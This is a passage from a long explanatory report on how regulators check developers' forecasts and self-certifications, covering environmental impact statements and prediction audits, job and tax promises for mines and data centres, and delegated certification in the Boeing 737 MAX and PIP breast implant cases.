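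The rules do not specify how deep the evaluation must go. If a mining company predicts that its pumps will lower the water table by two metres at the nearest farm, a government hydrologist could read the report and confirm that the method is standard. She could also ask for the computer model and rerun it with drier weather or more porous rock. Or she could drill test wells and measure how the ground responds. The FDA routinely does the equivalent of rerunning the model, but Interior's rules seem to allow an official to stop after confirming the method. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Agency NEPA Procedures Template* discourages new fieldwork such as drilling test wells, telling agencies to do new research only when it is essential to choosing between alternatives and the time and cost are reasonable.

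Legal Planet asks whether an agency could just certify that it had evaluated the draft, or would have to write its own assessment of the disputed points. It compares certification alone to a trial judge asking both sides for proposed findings and then signing the winner's version, a practice appeals courts tend to dislike. The Interior Department requires a written record, but this only partly settles the question because the record can be brief.

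Reviewers are also short of time. The 2023 amendments give agencies two years to finish an impact statement and one year for a short assessment, so the longer a developer spends on its draft, the less time remains to check it. The same amendments limit most statements to 150 pages. Statements have averaged 661 pages, according to another article in the National Law Review. A shorter document is easier to read but has less room to explain how its forecasts were made. The council's template allows appendices for data and calculations but not for further analysis.

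Two older court cases show what a poor evaluation looks like. In 1972 a federal appeals court found that the Federal Power Commission had largely abdicated its responsibility by relying on a New York power authority's environmental statement for its own transmission line. The court warned that an applicant's statement was likely to rest on "self-serving assumptions". In 1983 another appeals court considered the environmental statement for a plan to deepen the port at Galveston, Texas. A consulting firm had essentially written it, and the Army Corps of Engineers had only brief chances to review it. The firm was also working on the port's design, engineering and permits, which the court found "particularly troubling".

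Courts now have less room to second-guess an agency. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, a lower court had faulted the federal railway regulator for failing to consider the effects of additional oil drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in May 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). It told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what an impact statement covers and in how much detail.

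The majority ruled this way in part because it believed that judges had blocked or slowed many projects, and that agencies had responded by writing ever longer statements to protect themselves from lawsuits. Lawyers disagree about how new the standard is. Legal Planet's *The Outcome of the Seven Counties Case* (2025) likens it to a 1976 decision, while Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standards, changed them or invented new ones.

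The Court did not rule on statements written by developers. Before the decision, Legal Planet predicted that judges would be sceptical of such statements if the agency's review lacked credibility. Judges can still be sceptical, but an opponent now has to show that the agency acted unreasonably, and showing that a better forecast was available will rarely be enough.

Public comment can also catch errors. For example, a farmer may know that a stream runs dry in August even if the consultant surveyed it in April. The Interior Department no longer has to send drafts out for comment, though it may choose to, according to JD Supra's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures*. Practice now differs between agencies.

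### The European approach

The European Union has always let developers write their own assessments. Under its directive on environmental impact assessment, the developer supplies the report. Since amendments in 2014, the developer must make sure that "competent experts" prepare it, and the authority that decides on the project must have, or be able to get, enough expertise to examine it. The public has at least 30 days to comment.

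A hydrologist may be excellent at her job and still depend on mining companies for her next contract, so competence does not guarantee independence. The directive also does not say what makes an expert competent. The European rules add an explicit duty on the authority to have the knowledge it needs to check the report. They also guarantee that the public can see the developer's report before the decision, which Interior's procedures no longer do.

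The directive also requires governments to arrange monitoring after approval, but only of significant adverse effects. If the report wrongly concludes that an effect will be insignificant, the error may go undetected because the directive doesn't require anyone to measure that effect.

### What happened to the predictions

The largest of the three best-known audits is British. In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) examined 865 predictions about 28 projects that had received planning permission. They visited the sites, interviewed people and read the records. They could check only 488 of the predictions (56%), and judged 383 of those accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate.

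Wood and colleagues report a success rate of 79%, but this counts only the predictions that were clear enough, and had enough data behind them, to be checked later. The audit confirmed 44% of all predictions. The true overall rate could be anywhere from 44%, if none of the uncheckable predictions came true, to 88%, if all of them did.

The uncheckable predictions probably differ from the others, because authors have more reason to be vague when they are less confident of a forecast. If so, the accuracy of the uncheckable predictions was probably below 79%, though nobody can confirm that from these data.

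An American audit published in 1987 examined 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements. Only about 30% were clearly close to what happened. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague. Relatively few were inaccurate, and the audit found even fewer unanticipated impacts.

In Australia, Ralf Buckley's 1991 national audit considered only important predictions that were numerical and testable. Their average accuracy was 44%. This figure measures how close the predicted size of an effect came to the actual size, so the match with the British 44% is a coincidence. Predictions were less accurate when the actual effect was worse than predicted, averaging 33%, compared with 53% when it was the same or milder.

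British developers supplied their own statements, while American agencies were responsible for theirs. Comparing the audits' percentages is little help in deciding who should write the statements, because the audits scored predictions in different ways and covered different kinds of project. A fair test would randomly assign similar projects to different kinds of author, much as an experiment in Gujarat, India, did with pollution auditors. The audits are also decades old, and computer models have improved since. Better models would help with errors like those Buckley measured, but would not make vague predictions easier to check.

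### Why vague forecasts escape checking

In an invented example, a company forecasts that its mine "may cause some temporary deterioration in water quality". That forecast fits almost any outcome short of a disaster, because "may" allows for a clean river and even six years of pollution is arguably "temporary". The company could instead forecast that, while the mine operates, the monthly average of sulphate at the bridge two kilometres downstream will stay below 250 milligrams per litre. This forecast can turn out to be false, because it specifies what will happen, where, when and how much.

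A reviewer who asks only whether a forecast is reasonable may prefer a vague forecast to a precise one, since it is harder to fault. An auditor who counts accurate predictions may also reward vagueness. Suppose an assessment contains 100 precise forecasts, and half of them will come true. Its author picks the 40 she thinks are least likely to hold, of which only 10 will, and rewrites them in vague terms. The auditor can now check only the other 60 and finds 40 accurate, so the score rises from 50% to 67%, although the author knows no more about the project's effects than before. If the auditor counts the vague forecasts as accurate too, the score rises to 80%.

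Some predictions may be vague for an honest reason, because rivers and animals are hard to predict. An author can still express that doubt in a form others can check, by giving a range and a probability. For example, she might write, "There is a 90% chance that the water table will fall by between one and four metres." One wrong forecast of this kind doesn't discredit her, but over 100 of them, about 90 of the results should fall inside the ranges. If only 60 do, she was overconfident. If she makes the ranges very wide to be safe, readers can at least see how little she knows.

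Even a clear prediction cannot be checked unless somebody takes the measurements. Wood and colleagues gave lack of data, vagueness and timing as main reasons why they could not check predictions. Timing matters because nobody can check in year five what a company predicts for year thirty. If nobody measured sulphate in a river before a mine opened, a high reading afterwards does not establish that the mine caused it.

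Some environmental impact statements cover too short a period to address long-term harm. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined nine mining projects with a risk of acid drainage, which occurs when air and water react with newly exposed rock. The drainage can last for decades or centuries after a mine closes, but most of the statements stopped between zero and four years after closure. Only one covered a period consistent with the scientific evidence. An audit of predictions would not count this omission as an error, because the other statements made no predictions about the later years.

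Developers can also explain away a failed prediction when it depends on loosely worded mitigation measures. Suppose a company predicts that a stream will be safe once the company has installed a treatment plant "where feasible". If it never builds the plant and the stream becomes acidic, it can say that the prediction depended on a plant that wasn't feasible. Singh and colleagues found wording this loose in roughly 5% to 11% of mitigation measures. Many of the monitoring plans they read were only commitments to write a monitoring plan later.

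An agency has the most power to get checkable forecasts while the company still needs its approval. It could reject any major forecast that lacks a quantity, place or date, and require the company to pay for the measurements needed to test each one. This would cost money and might make companies more cautious about what they predict. Without these requirements, though, auditors will keep finding that they can't check a large part of the assessment.

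### Why so few assessments find significant harm

Singh and colleagues also examined how often assessments predict serious damage. They read 68 statements from seven places: British Columbia, California, the Mexican state of Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. The projects varied widely, but the number of significant impacts predicted was low everywhere. The median was two per statement from the project itself and zero from its combined effect with other projects.

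About a fifth of the statements rated the significance of impacts both before and after mitigation. Together, they listed 447 significant impacts for which the developer proposed mitigation. They rated only 22 of these as still significant after mitigation and downgraded the other 425, or 95%. Yet Singh and colleagues found no statement that assessed both how well its mitigation would work and how uncertain that was. The statements also did not discuss scientists' existing doubts about some common measures, such as building new fish habitat to replace what a project destroys.

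The word "significant" is also open to interpretation. In 69% of the statements, the assessors did not clearly explain how they defined it, and in every statement they relied on professional judgement for most or all of their verdicts. Judgement is unavoidable because no instrument can measure how much the loss of a wetland matters. But if the assessors don't give their reasons, a reviewer cannot tell whether another expert would have agreed. In five of the seven New Zealand statements, teams of Maori stakeholders made part of the judgement instead of the developer's consultants, by identifying the cultural values at risk and assessing the harm to them.

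Singh and colleagues acknowledge a more favourable explanation for the low numbers, which is that the worst projects may never get as far as a full statement. A company that knows it will face an assessment may drop a bad site, or move a road away from a wetland, before it files anything. The statement then reports little harm because the law has already led the company to avoid most of it, and little of that effect appears in the document.

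This probably explains some of the pattern. The British audit is consistent with it, because Wood and colleagues found only six unpredicted impacts across 28 projects, though they may have missed others where data were lacking. But early redesign cannot explain why 425 significant impacts became insignificant, because those harms were still in the design when the assessors evaluated it. Those reductions depend on the mitigation working. It may well have worked in most cases, but finding out would require someone to visit the sites after construction, check that the companies did what they promised, and measure the effects on rivers and fish.

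## Who checks promises of jobs, tax revenue and low costs?

Governments often approve a mine or factory that will damage its surroundings because they expect jobs and taxes in return. The developer usually forecasts both the benefits and the harm. Planning officials, economists hired by the state, utility commissions and courts may review the economic figures before approval, but few governments later check whether the jobs and taxes arrived. Some governments and electricity companies therefore focus less on judging the forecast and more on contracts that make the developer pay if it is wrong.

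### How 1,000 jobs can become 300

A developer's economists start with direct jobs, meaning people who will work on the site. They then multiply that number to include jobs at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their wages. The multiplier usually comes from an input-output model, which is built on a table of how much each industry buys from every other. In a simplified version, suppose that people and firms in a region spend half of every dollar they receive within the region. The first dollar leads to another 50 cents of local spending, then 25 cents, and so on:

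1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2.

If each recipient of a project's money spends only a third of it locally, the multiplier is 1.5. The standard model also assumes that the region has enough idle workers and that wages don't rise, so a new mine takes nobody away from another employer. What Works Growth's *Multipliers from input-output analysis tend to overstate any additional local employment generated* warns against relying on the model's figures. The Upjohn Institute's *What are realistic job multipliers?* puts the typical multiplier at about 1.5 locally and 2.0 statewide, while policymakers often use 2.0 and 2.7. Bartik and Sotherland's *Local Job Multipliers in the United States* (2019) found that high-tech jobs may have a multiplier close to 3, but only in places that already have a lot of high-tech industry.

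The other important choice is the baseline, or what would happen without the project:

extra jobs = (direct jobs with the project − direct jobs without it) × multiplier.

In a hypothetical example, a company says its expanded mine will support 1,000 jobs, based on 500 employees and a multiplier of 2. With a multiplier of 1.5, the total falls to 750. But the existing mine employs 300 people and would stay open anyway, so approving the expansion would add only 200 direct jobs, or 300 in total with the lower multiplier. The company's figure counts all the jobs connected with the mine, including those that would exist without the approval.

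A reviewer should adjust tax forecasts in the same way, by subtracting the tax the existing mine would pay anyway, any credits the company will claim, and the cost of new public roads or power lines.

The baseline is especially hard to establish when a government offers a subsidy, because only the company knows whether it would have come without one. A review of 34 estimates from 30 US studies concluded that typical state and local incentives change the location decisions of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive them. A $10 million subsidy for 500 jobs appears to cost $20,000 a job. But if such subsidies change the decision 25% of the time, each job they actually create costs $80,000 on average, and if they change it 2% of the time, each costs $1 million.

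### What British Columbia's mines delivered

No government agency in the Canadian province of British Columbia systematically checks whether mines deliver the benefits they forecast, according to Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey (2025), in *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector*. Researchers have had to piece this together from public documents. Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Years late and millions short*, examined three coal mines, Willow Creek, Wolverine and Brule, over the years 1999 to 2019. A local news outlet, in Tumbler RidgeLines' *Environmental Impact Assessments not living up to promise, says study* (2023), gives the totals:

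| | Forecast | Actual | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (person-years) | 12,245 | 7,260 | 59% |
| Corporate tax (Canadian dollars) | $250 million | $86 million | 34% |

The corporate tax also came late. One owner paid some in 2010 but got it back after making losses, so by 2016 the mines had made no net contribution. Two of the three mines had opened behind schedule, Willow Creek in 2005 instead of 1999 and Wolverine in 2007 instead of 2005.

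CTV News' *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis* reported that the province's mining association called the study's information outdated. Brian Sullivan, the head of Conuma, which bought the mines in 2016, told Tumbler RidgeLines that the mines and their supporting businesses now employed about 1,100 people, and that the company had paid roughly $100 million in provincial and federal tax in 2022 alone. He also argued that when a mine closes because prices are low, the coal stays in the ground for later. He has a point, since an audit that ends in 2019 cannot establish what the mines will eventually pay. But payments are worth less when they are delayed. At an interest rate of 5%, $100 million paid 20 years late is worth about $38 million on the date it was due.

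Three mines in one district are a small sample. *Does regulation delay mines?* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a later audit by some of the same researchers, covers all 27 mines that the province had approved since 1995 and that were due to open by 2022. Thirteen had never operated, and only seven had opened on time. Companies most often blamed economic conditions such as low metal prices. The 17 mines with usable employment data had delivered, on average, 12% of the jobs forecast.

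The 12% figure covers all 17 mines, 13 of which never opened. The four that did open fell short by 47% on average, but this average gives a gravel mine with 50 promised jobs as much weight as a copper mine with 400. Together, the four companies forecast 853 jobs and delivered 704, a shortfall of only 17%. The audit is therefore better evidence that many approved mines never open than that working mines employ far fewer people than promised. A mine that never opens also does less of the environmental damage that the jobs were meant to justify, although some companies had already begun construction. Companies in the province don't have to report how many people their mines employ, so outsiders couldn't assemble a larger sample.

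### Railways, roads and dams

Governments' own projects also cost more and deliver less than forecast, on average. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 public investments in 104 countries. Railways cost an average of 40% more than forecast and carried 34% fewer passengers. With both errors, a railway forecast to produce $2 in benefits for every dollar of cost would produce about 94 cents. Roads cost 24% more than forecast and dams 85% more. Benefits were forecast much more accurately than costs, and fell only 6% short overall.

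Forecasters can be honest and still produce this pattern. Suppose ten proposed railways would each carry 10 million passengers a year, and honest forecasts for them range from 7 million to 13 million. If the government builds the one with the highest forecast, it will carry 3 million fewer passengers a year than predicted. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that such selection may affect their data. A reviewer can allow for it by comparing a new forecast with the results of similar projects, if somebody recorded them.

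Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, disputes the further claim that errors this large imply wasteful projects. The database covers construction costs and first-year demand, but not running costs, later growth or benefits to people who don't use the project. Välilä's simulations suggest that a project can miss its forecasts badly and still be worth building.

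### A coal mine in court

A proposal to extend the Warkworth coal mine in New South Wales, Australia, received an unusually thorough review. Rio Tinto, the mine's majority owner, wanted to expand towards the village of Bulga, and the state government approved the plan. A residents' association appealed to the state's Land and Environment Court, which could hear economists from both sides and decide the application afresh.

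The company relied partly on an input-output model from the Hunter Valley Research Foundation, which predicted 44,675 more jobs if the mine ran until 2031 than if it closed in 2021. The judgment, NSW Land and Environment Court (2013), records that each "job" meant one person working full-time for one year. Spread over the 21 years from 2011 to 2031, that comes to about 2,100 people at a time, including those at suppliers and shops.

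Richard Denniss, the residents' economist, objected that the model used survey data from 2001 and assumed that the new jobs would go to unemployed people, although skilled miners were scarce. The foundation's economist replied that the region had enough skilled people out of work. The court heard that unemployment in the mine's council area was 1.1%, according to InvestSMART's *Rio fails basic maths at the coalface*. Denniss also calculated that if every industry in Australia counted its indirect jobs this way, their job totals would add up to about twice the country's workforce.

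In April 2013 the judge refused the extension. He found that weaknesses in the data and assumptions made the model's conclusions less reliable. He also thought the model could not help him weigh jobs against noise or damage to the village. The company complained that the decision obstructed job creation, but Martin (2013) pointed out in *Really Rio?* that the judge had spent a good deal of time on jobs. The problems with the economic evidence were only one reason for the refusal, so nobody can say whether they would have been enough by themselves.

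A higher court upheld the refusal in 2014. The lawyers Parker and Bergman objected in *Warkworth mine* that a court could overturn a project that had already passed three levels of assessment, by the company's experts, the planning department and an independent commission. But it is also worrying that the jobs figure passed all three and was seriously questioned only in court, where an opposing economist could challenge it.

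The court's review forced the company to apply again. This time the Planning Assessment Commission's *Warkworth Continuation Project* (2015) called the economic benefits "undeniable", including the continuation of about 1,187 jobs. Caruana's *NSW environment defends sums on Warkworth* reports that the state had also hired the consultancy Deloitte Access Economics, which supported the main conclusions of the company's cost-benefit analysis. The commission approved the mine later that year.

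The NSW Department of Planning's *Guidelines for the economic assessment of mining and coal seam gas proposals* (2015) set out how developers should estimate the benefits to the state's own residents and the net gain in workers' incomes. Disputes have continued over the baseline, meaning what would happen without the mine. The latest concerns Hunter Valley Operations, a large coal mine near Warkworth. Economist Nicki Hutley (2026) objected that nobody could count its benefits to local suppliers without knowing whether those firms would sell less, and how much lower their margins would be, if the mine did not go ahead. She noted that the state's planning commission had found no additional benefit to suppliers at another mine, Mangoola, because they would earn similar margins either way. The advocacy group ACCR (2025) reran an earlier cost-benefit analysis of Hunter Valley Operations using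 the state treasury's current guidance and a fuller count of emissions. The net benefit fell from A$7.84 billion to A$0.94 billion without any new measurement at the mine. It fell below zero when the group also assumed coal prices more in line with the Paris climate agreement.

The planning department sent its own review, the *Hunter Valley Operations Continuation Project Assessment Report* (2026), to the independent commission deciding whether to approve the mine. The commission approved it with conditions in September (Mishra, 2026, *NSW approves HVO coal mine continuation with conditions*). Outsiders can redo a developer's calculations, but the decision-maker can still choose to rely on the developer's version.

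A government can also commission its own review of a developer's claims. New Zealand's Department of Conservation commissioned a review of the developer's economic assessment when deciding whether to let the proposed Te Kuha mine use part of its land (Dickson 2014). Such a review gives officials expertise they may lack, but the choice of economist matters. In New South Wales, critics have accused the planning department of replacing its usual consultants with an economist close to the industry for two other projects.

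### Data centres

A data centre developer typically promises jobs and local tax revenue, and asks for a tax exemption and a very large supply of electricity. Virginia has more data centres than any other US state, and its legislature's audit commission reviewed the industry in December 2024. It found that a typical large building needs about 1,500 construction workers at the busiest point but only about 50 full-time workers once it opens. If all 1,500 stayed for 18 months, they would do 2,250 person-years of work, more than twice what the permanent staff would do in 20 years. A developer can truthfully advertise either number, so a council should ask how long the jobs last.

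Virginia exempts data centres from sales tax on their equipment, which cost the state $928 million in the 2023 financial year. In 2019 the same commission had estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. That is far above the usual 2% to 25%, but it is plausible for data centres, which can serve distant customers and choose among many states with similar exemptions. Even so, the auditors found that the exemption brought back only roughly half of the state revenue it gave up. This result depends heavily on the 90% estimate. An exemption that returns 50 cents on the dollar when it attracts 90% of the investment would return only about 14 cents if it attracted 25%.

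A county may still gain overall, since it collects property tax on the buildings while the state bears most of the cost of the exemption. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, reported in April 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year to such exemptions. The cost can also grow quickly. Texas had by then raised its forecast for one year from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years.

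Outsiders often can't check the claims because the developer has asked local officials to sign a confidentiality agreement. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or planned data centres had signed one. Companies have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, since news of a purchase can push up the price of land. But an agreement that covers water or electricity use also keeps residents and independent engineers from testing the forecast before the vote. In The Dalles, Oregon, the city went to court to keep Google's water use from a newspaper. According to figures released in 2022, the company's data centres had used more than a quarter of the city's water the year before. Virginia's auditors, however, found that most data centres there used no more water than a large office building, and that a few used far more. A council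 therefore needs the figure for the particular site and cooling system, which the agreement may hide.

### Deposits and minimum payments

Electricity forecasts can be unreliable even when they are public, because a developer may ask several utilities to supply the same data centre and build only where it gets the best offer. If each utility builds power lines for it, most of those lines will have no customer, and households and other businesses may have to pay for them. State utility commissions are supposed to prevent this, because they decide which costs a utility may pass on to customers. But they can't easily tell a serious request from a speculative one, and the utility has little reason to be sceptical if it earns a return on whatever it builds.

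A deposit makes the developer reveal how confident it is. Suppose a connection is worth $50 million to a developer that builds, and a developer that withdraws loses a $10 million deposit. A developer with a 60% chance of building expects to gain $30 million and lose $4 million, so it stays in the queue. One with a 10% chance expects to gain $5 million and lose $9 million, so it leaves. The utility doesn't need to know either developer's chance of building. The cost of a drug trial deters companies with hopeless drugs in much the same way, as Tetenov argued.

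In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved a version of this for the utility AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years, new large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they need, even if they use less. They must also show they can afford it and pay a fee if they leave early. Requests for new supply then fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Many of the requests that disappeared were probably speculative, but some may have come from serious developers who took their projects to another state. We can't tell from the total how many there were of each.

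Other states have chosen different terms. A 2025 Texas law requires large electricity users to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. In November 2025 Virginia's commission approved 14-year contracts for the utility Dominion's largest customers, who must pay for power lines based on at least 85% of their contracted demand and for generation based on at least 60%. These rules protect other customers if a data centre uses less power than forecast, but do little if it uses as much as promised and that demand raises electricity prices for everyone.

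### Clawbacks

A clawback is a contract term that makes a developer repay a subsidy if it breaks its promises. If a company receives $20 million for 500 jobs and creates only 300, a proportional clawback recovers $8 million. In 2020 Ohio ordered General Motors to repay $28 million of the more than $60 million it had received in tax credits. The company had closed its Lordstown car factory, which it had promised to keep open until at least 2027.

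A government can also pay only after the jobs appear, so that it has nothing to recover. In 2017 Wisconsin offered the electronics maker Foxconn up to $2.85 billion in tax credits for a factory with 13,000 jobs. Foxconn hired far fewer people, and in 2020 the state refused to pay. In 2021 the two sides agreed on a deal worth up to $80 million for 1,454 jobs. The state protected that money without having to predict the market for television screens. But local governments had already borrowed heavily to prepare the site, and the tax-credit contract did not protect them.

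Terms like these can replace some advance checking because officials can count the payroll later instead of arguing over a forecast. The company also has a reason to promise only what it expects to deliver. These terms work only if the contract defines a job, someone other than the company can check the payroll, and the company can still pay what it owes. Officials must also be willing to demand the money, which is awkward when a struggling employer threatens to leave. Al Bouchi and colleagues want British Columbia's mines to report jobs, taxes and production every year against their original forecasts in a public registry, with an independent body to audit the reports and recommend penalties.

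However, a payroll count can't show whether a company would have created the jobs without a subsidy. A company that would have hired 500 people anyway will meet its target and keep the money, so a government still has to assess before it signs whether the subsidy is likely to change anything. Repayment also can't restore a village or a wetland that the developer has already dug up, so the government has to check forecasts of that kind of harm before it gives permission.

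## What happens when a company certifies its own product or picks its certifier?

Regulators often have too few skilled people to check claims before approval, so some delegate certification. In American aviation, the company's own employees do much of the checking, and for medical devices in Europe, a private body that the company chooses and pays does it. Much of this work succeeds, but in the best-known failures, people inside the company knew the decisive fact and the official check gave outsiders no reliable way to find it.

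### Why regulators delegate

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner before any US airline can fly it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, explains that the law lets the FAA delegate much of this work because its own staff is limited. A manufacturer's engineers also know their product better than a visiting official can. The FAA has delegated for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

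Most of that work is routine. An engineer who has watched hundreds of flammability tests on seat covers can safely sign off on another, which frees an FAA engineer to examine a new flight-control system. But the FAA has to know which parts of an aircraft are new or dangerous, and it learns much of that from the manufacturer.

Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found the FAA had too few inspectors and too small a travel budget to oversee maintenance at United Airlines.

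The manufacturer still pays the employees who act for the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives" at the time of the MAX investigations, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. A delegation programme the FAA created in 2005 had also given it less say over which employees did the work.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines sat in a different position and made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

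In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about this evidence, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that any of them told the FAA. The rules did not require Boeing to share the evidence.

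In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, as an addition to an older system, because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorized to represent the FAA agreed. That year the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

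In 2015 a Boeing employee authorized to represent the FAA asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, to misfire. Boeing kept the single-sensor design. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's stabilizer at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee that investigated could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Later that year an authorized representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, but the FAA never heard about the concern.

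The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. The FAA made its first detailed analysis of MCAS only in January 2019. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way. The two crashes killed 346 people on board.

Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. After the first crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying, although its own analysis suggested about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. A draft FAA review in early 2019 concluded that Boeing had followed the rules in what it told the agency about MCAS. If that is right, a representative could follow every rule and the FAA could still be unaware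 of the main danger.

In a survey that Boeing ran in November 2016 and a whistleblower later gave to the committee, 39% of the responding representatives said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it. Of the 39%, four in five had felt such pressure more than once. Some respondents blamed their dual role as company experts and FAA representatives. Boeing's chief executive replied that 97% understood the process for reporting pressure, but people can understand the process and still be afraid to use it. Later accounts often apply the survey's figures to all of Boeing's representatives, though only a little over 520 took part, perhaps a third of the total, and they may not have been typical. The survey also can't show how often pressure changed a decision.

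### The 2020 law and the return of delegation

Congress had been urging the FAA to delegate more certification work, but the crashes changed its mind. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes a law of December 2020 that repealed two earlier provisions meant to speed up certification, partly by making fuller use of delegation. The law also forbids undue pressure on, or other interference with, manufacturers' employees who act for the FAA. The FAA must approve each employee chosen for this work since January 2022, and supervisors who interfere face civil penalties (text of the law on govinfo), but the manufacturer still employs and pays these people.

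The FAA or its delegate must approve an aircraft's design and then issue an airworthiness certificate for every finished aircraft, to confirm that the factory built it to that design. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that findings over eight months were comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates, and it returned the work to Boeing in full from 20 July 2026.

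Having Boeing and the FAA check aircraft in alternating weeks is an easy way to back-check Boeing's work, but the FAA's announcement includes no figures. The two also checked different aircraft, and Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results. This check could not catch another design flaw like MCAS, because an aircraft passes if it matches its design, even if the design is dangerous.

The FAA kept closer control when it reviewed the design of the smaller MAX-7. In its statement approving the aircraft that August, the FAA (2026) reported that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot alerts and other new or safety-critical features. It had also required changes to the flight-control software. The review took almost ten years, partly because Boeing had to redesign the engine's anti-ice system.

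The FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories remains weak. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air. That October, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) that this oversight was not effective. Reuters reported in *US watchdog criticizes FAA oversight of Boeing production* that the FAA's audits were not thorough enough to identify key faults on the production line. The FAA has since raised its limit on MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 47 (Funk, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, 2026).

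In November 2026 the FAA ordered inspections of 787s because missing records of some production checks raised concerns that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*, 2026). The same month the inspector general opened another audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026). Delegation is also spreading to other work. NBAA (2025), a business aviation association, reported that the FAA now lets approved companies do some of the certification of airmen, a category that includes pilots.

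### Breast implants and Europe's notified bodies

In the European Union, makers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a national authority has approved. The manufacturer can choose a notified body in any member state and pays its fees. The certificate allows sales throughout the EU.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German company TÜV Rheinland as its certifier. For most of the 2000s, PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 *Schmitt* judgment, TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants themselves inspected. PIP's staff hid the evidence before each visit.

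Checking the purchase records might have exposed the fraud. A factory that sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, for example, would need 30 tonnes of approved gel, so invoices for only five tonnes would be hard to explain. This check uses the company's own records, but to defeat it the company would have to falsify its supplier's accounts as well as its own.

An unusual number of ruptures alerted French government inspectors, who found the industrial silicone in March 2010. By then about 300,000 women had PIP implants. A British expert review in 2012 found that PIP implants ruptured two to six times as often as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

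Ten years before the French discovery, the FDA sent its own inspector to the PIP factory because the company wanted to sell saline-filled implants in America. The FDA then sent PIP a warning letter listing at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice. The inspector had found serious problems at a factory that TÜV went on certifying, though not the silicone fraud, which probably began later. One case can't establish that TÜV's fees made it lenient. Experiments that change who pays the auditor are better evidence.

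Weak rules were also to blame. The Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021.

The European Commission recommended unannounced audits in 2013, and a regulation adopted in 2017 made them compulsory at least once every five years. The regulation also requires notified bodies to test samples of the product and, normally, to replace a manufacturer's lead auditor after three years. A manufacturer must disclose whether another notified body has refused its application, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient one. Experts from the Commission and other member states help to assess the notified bodies, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays the body that certifies its product.

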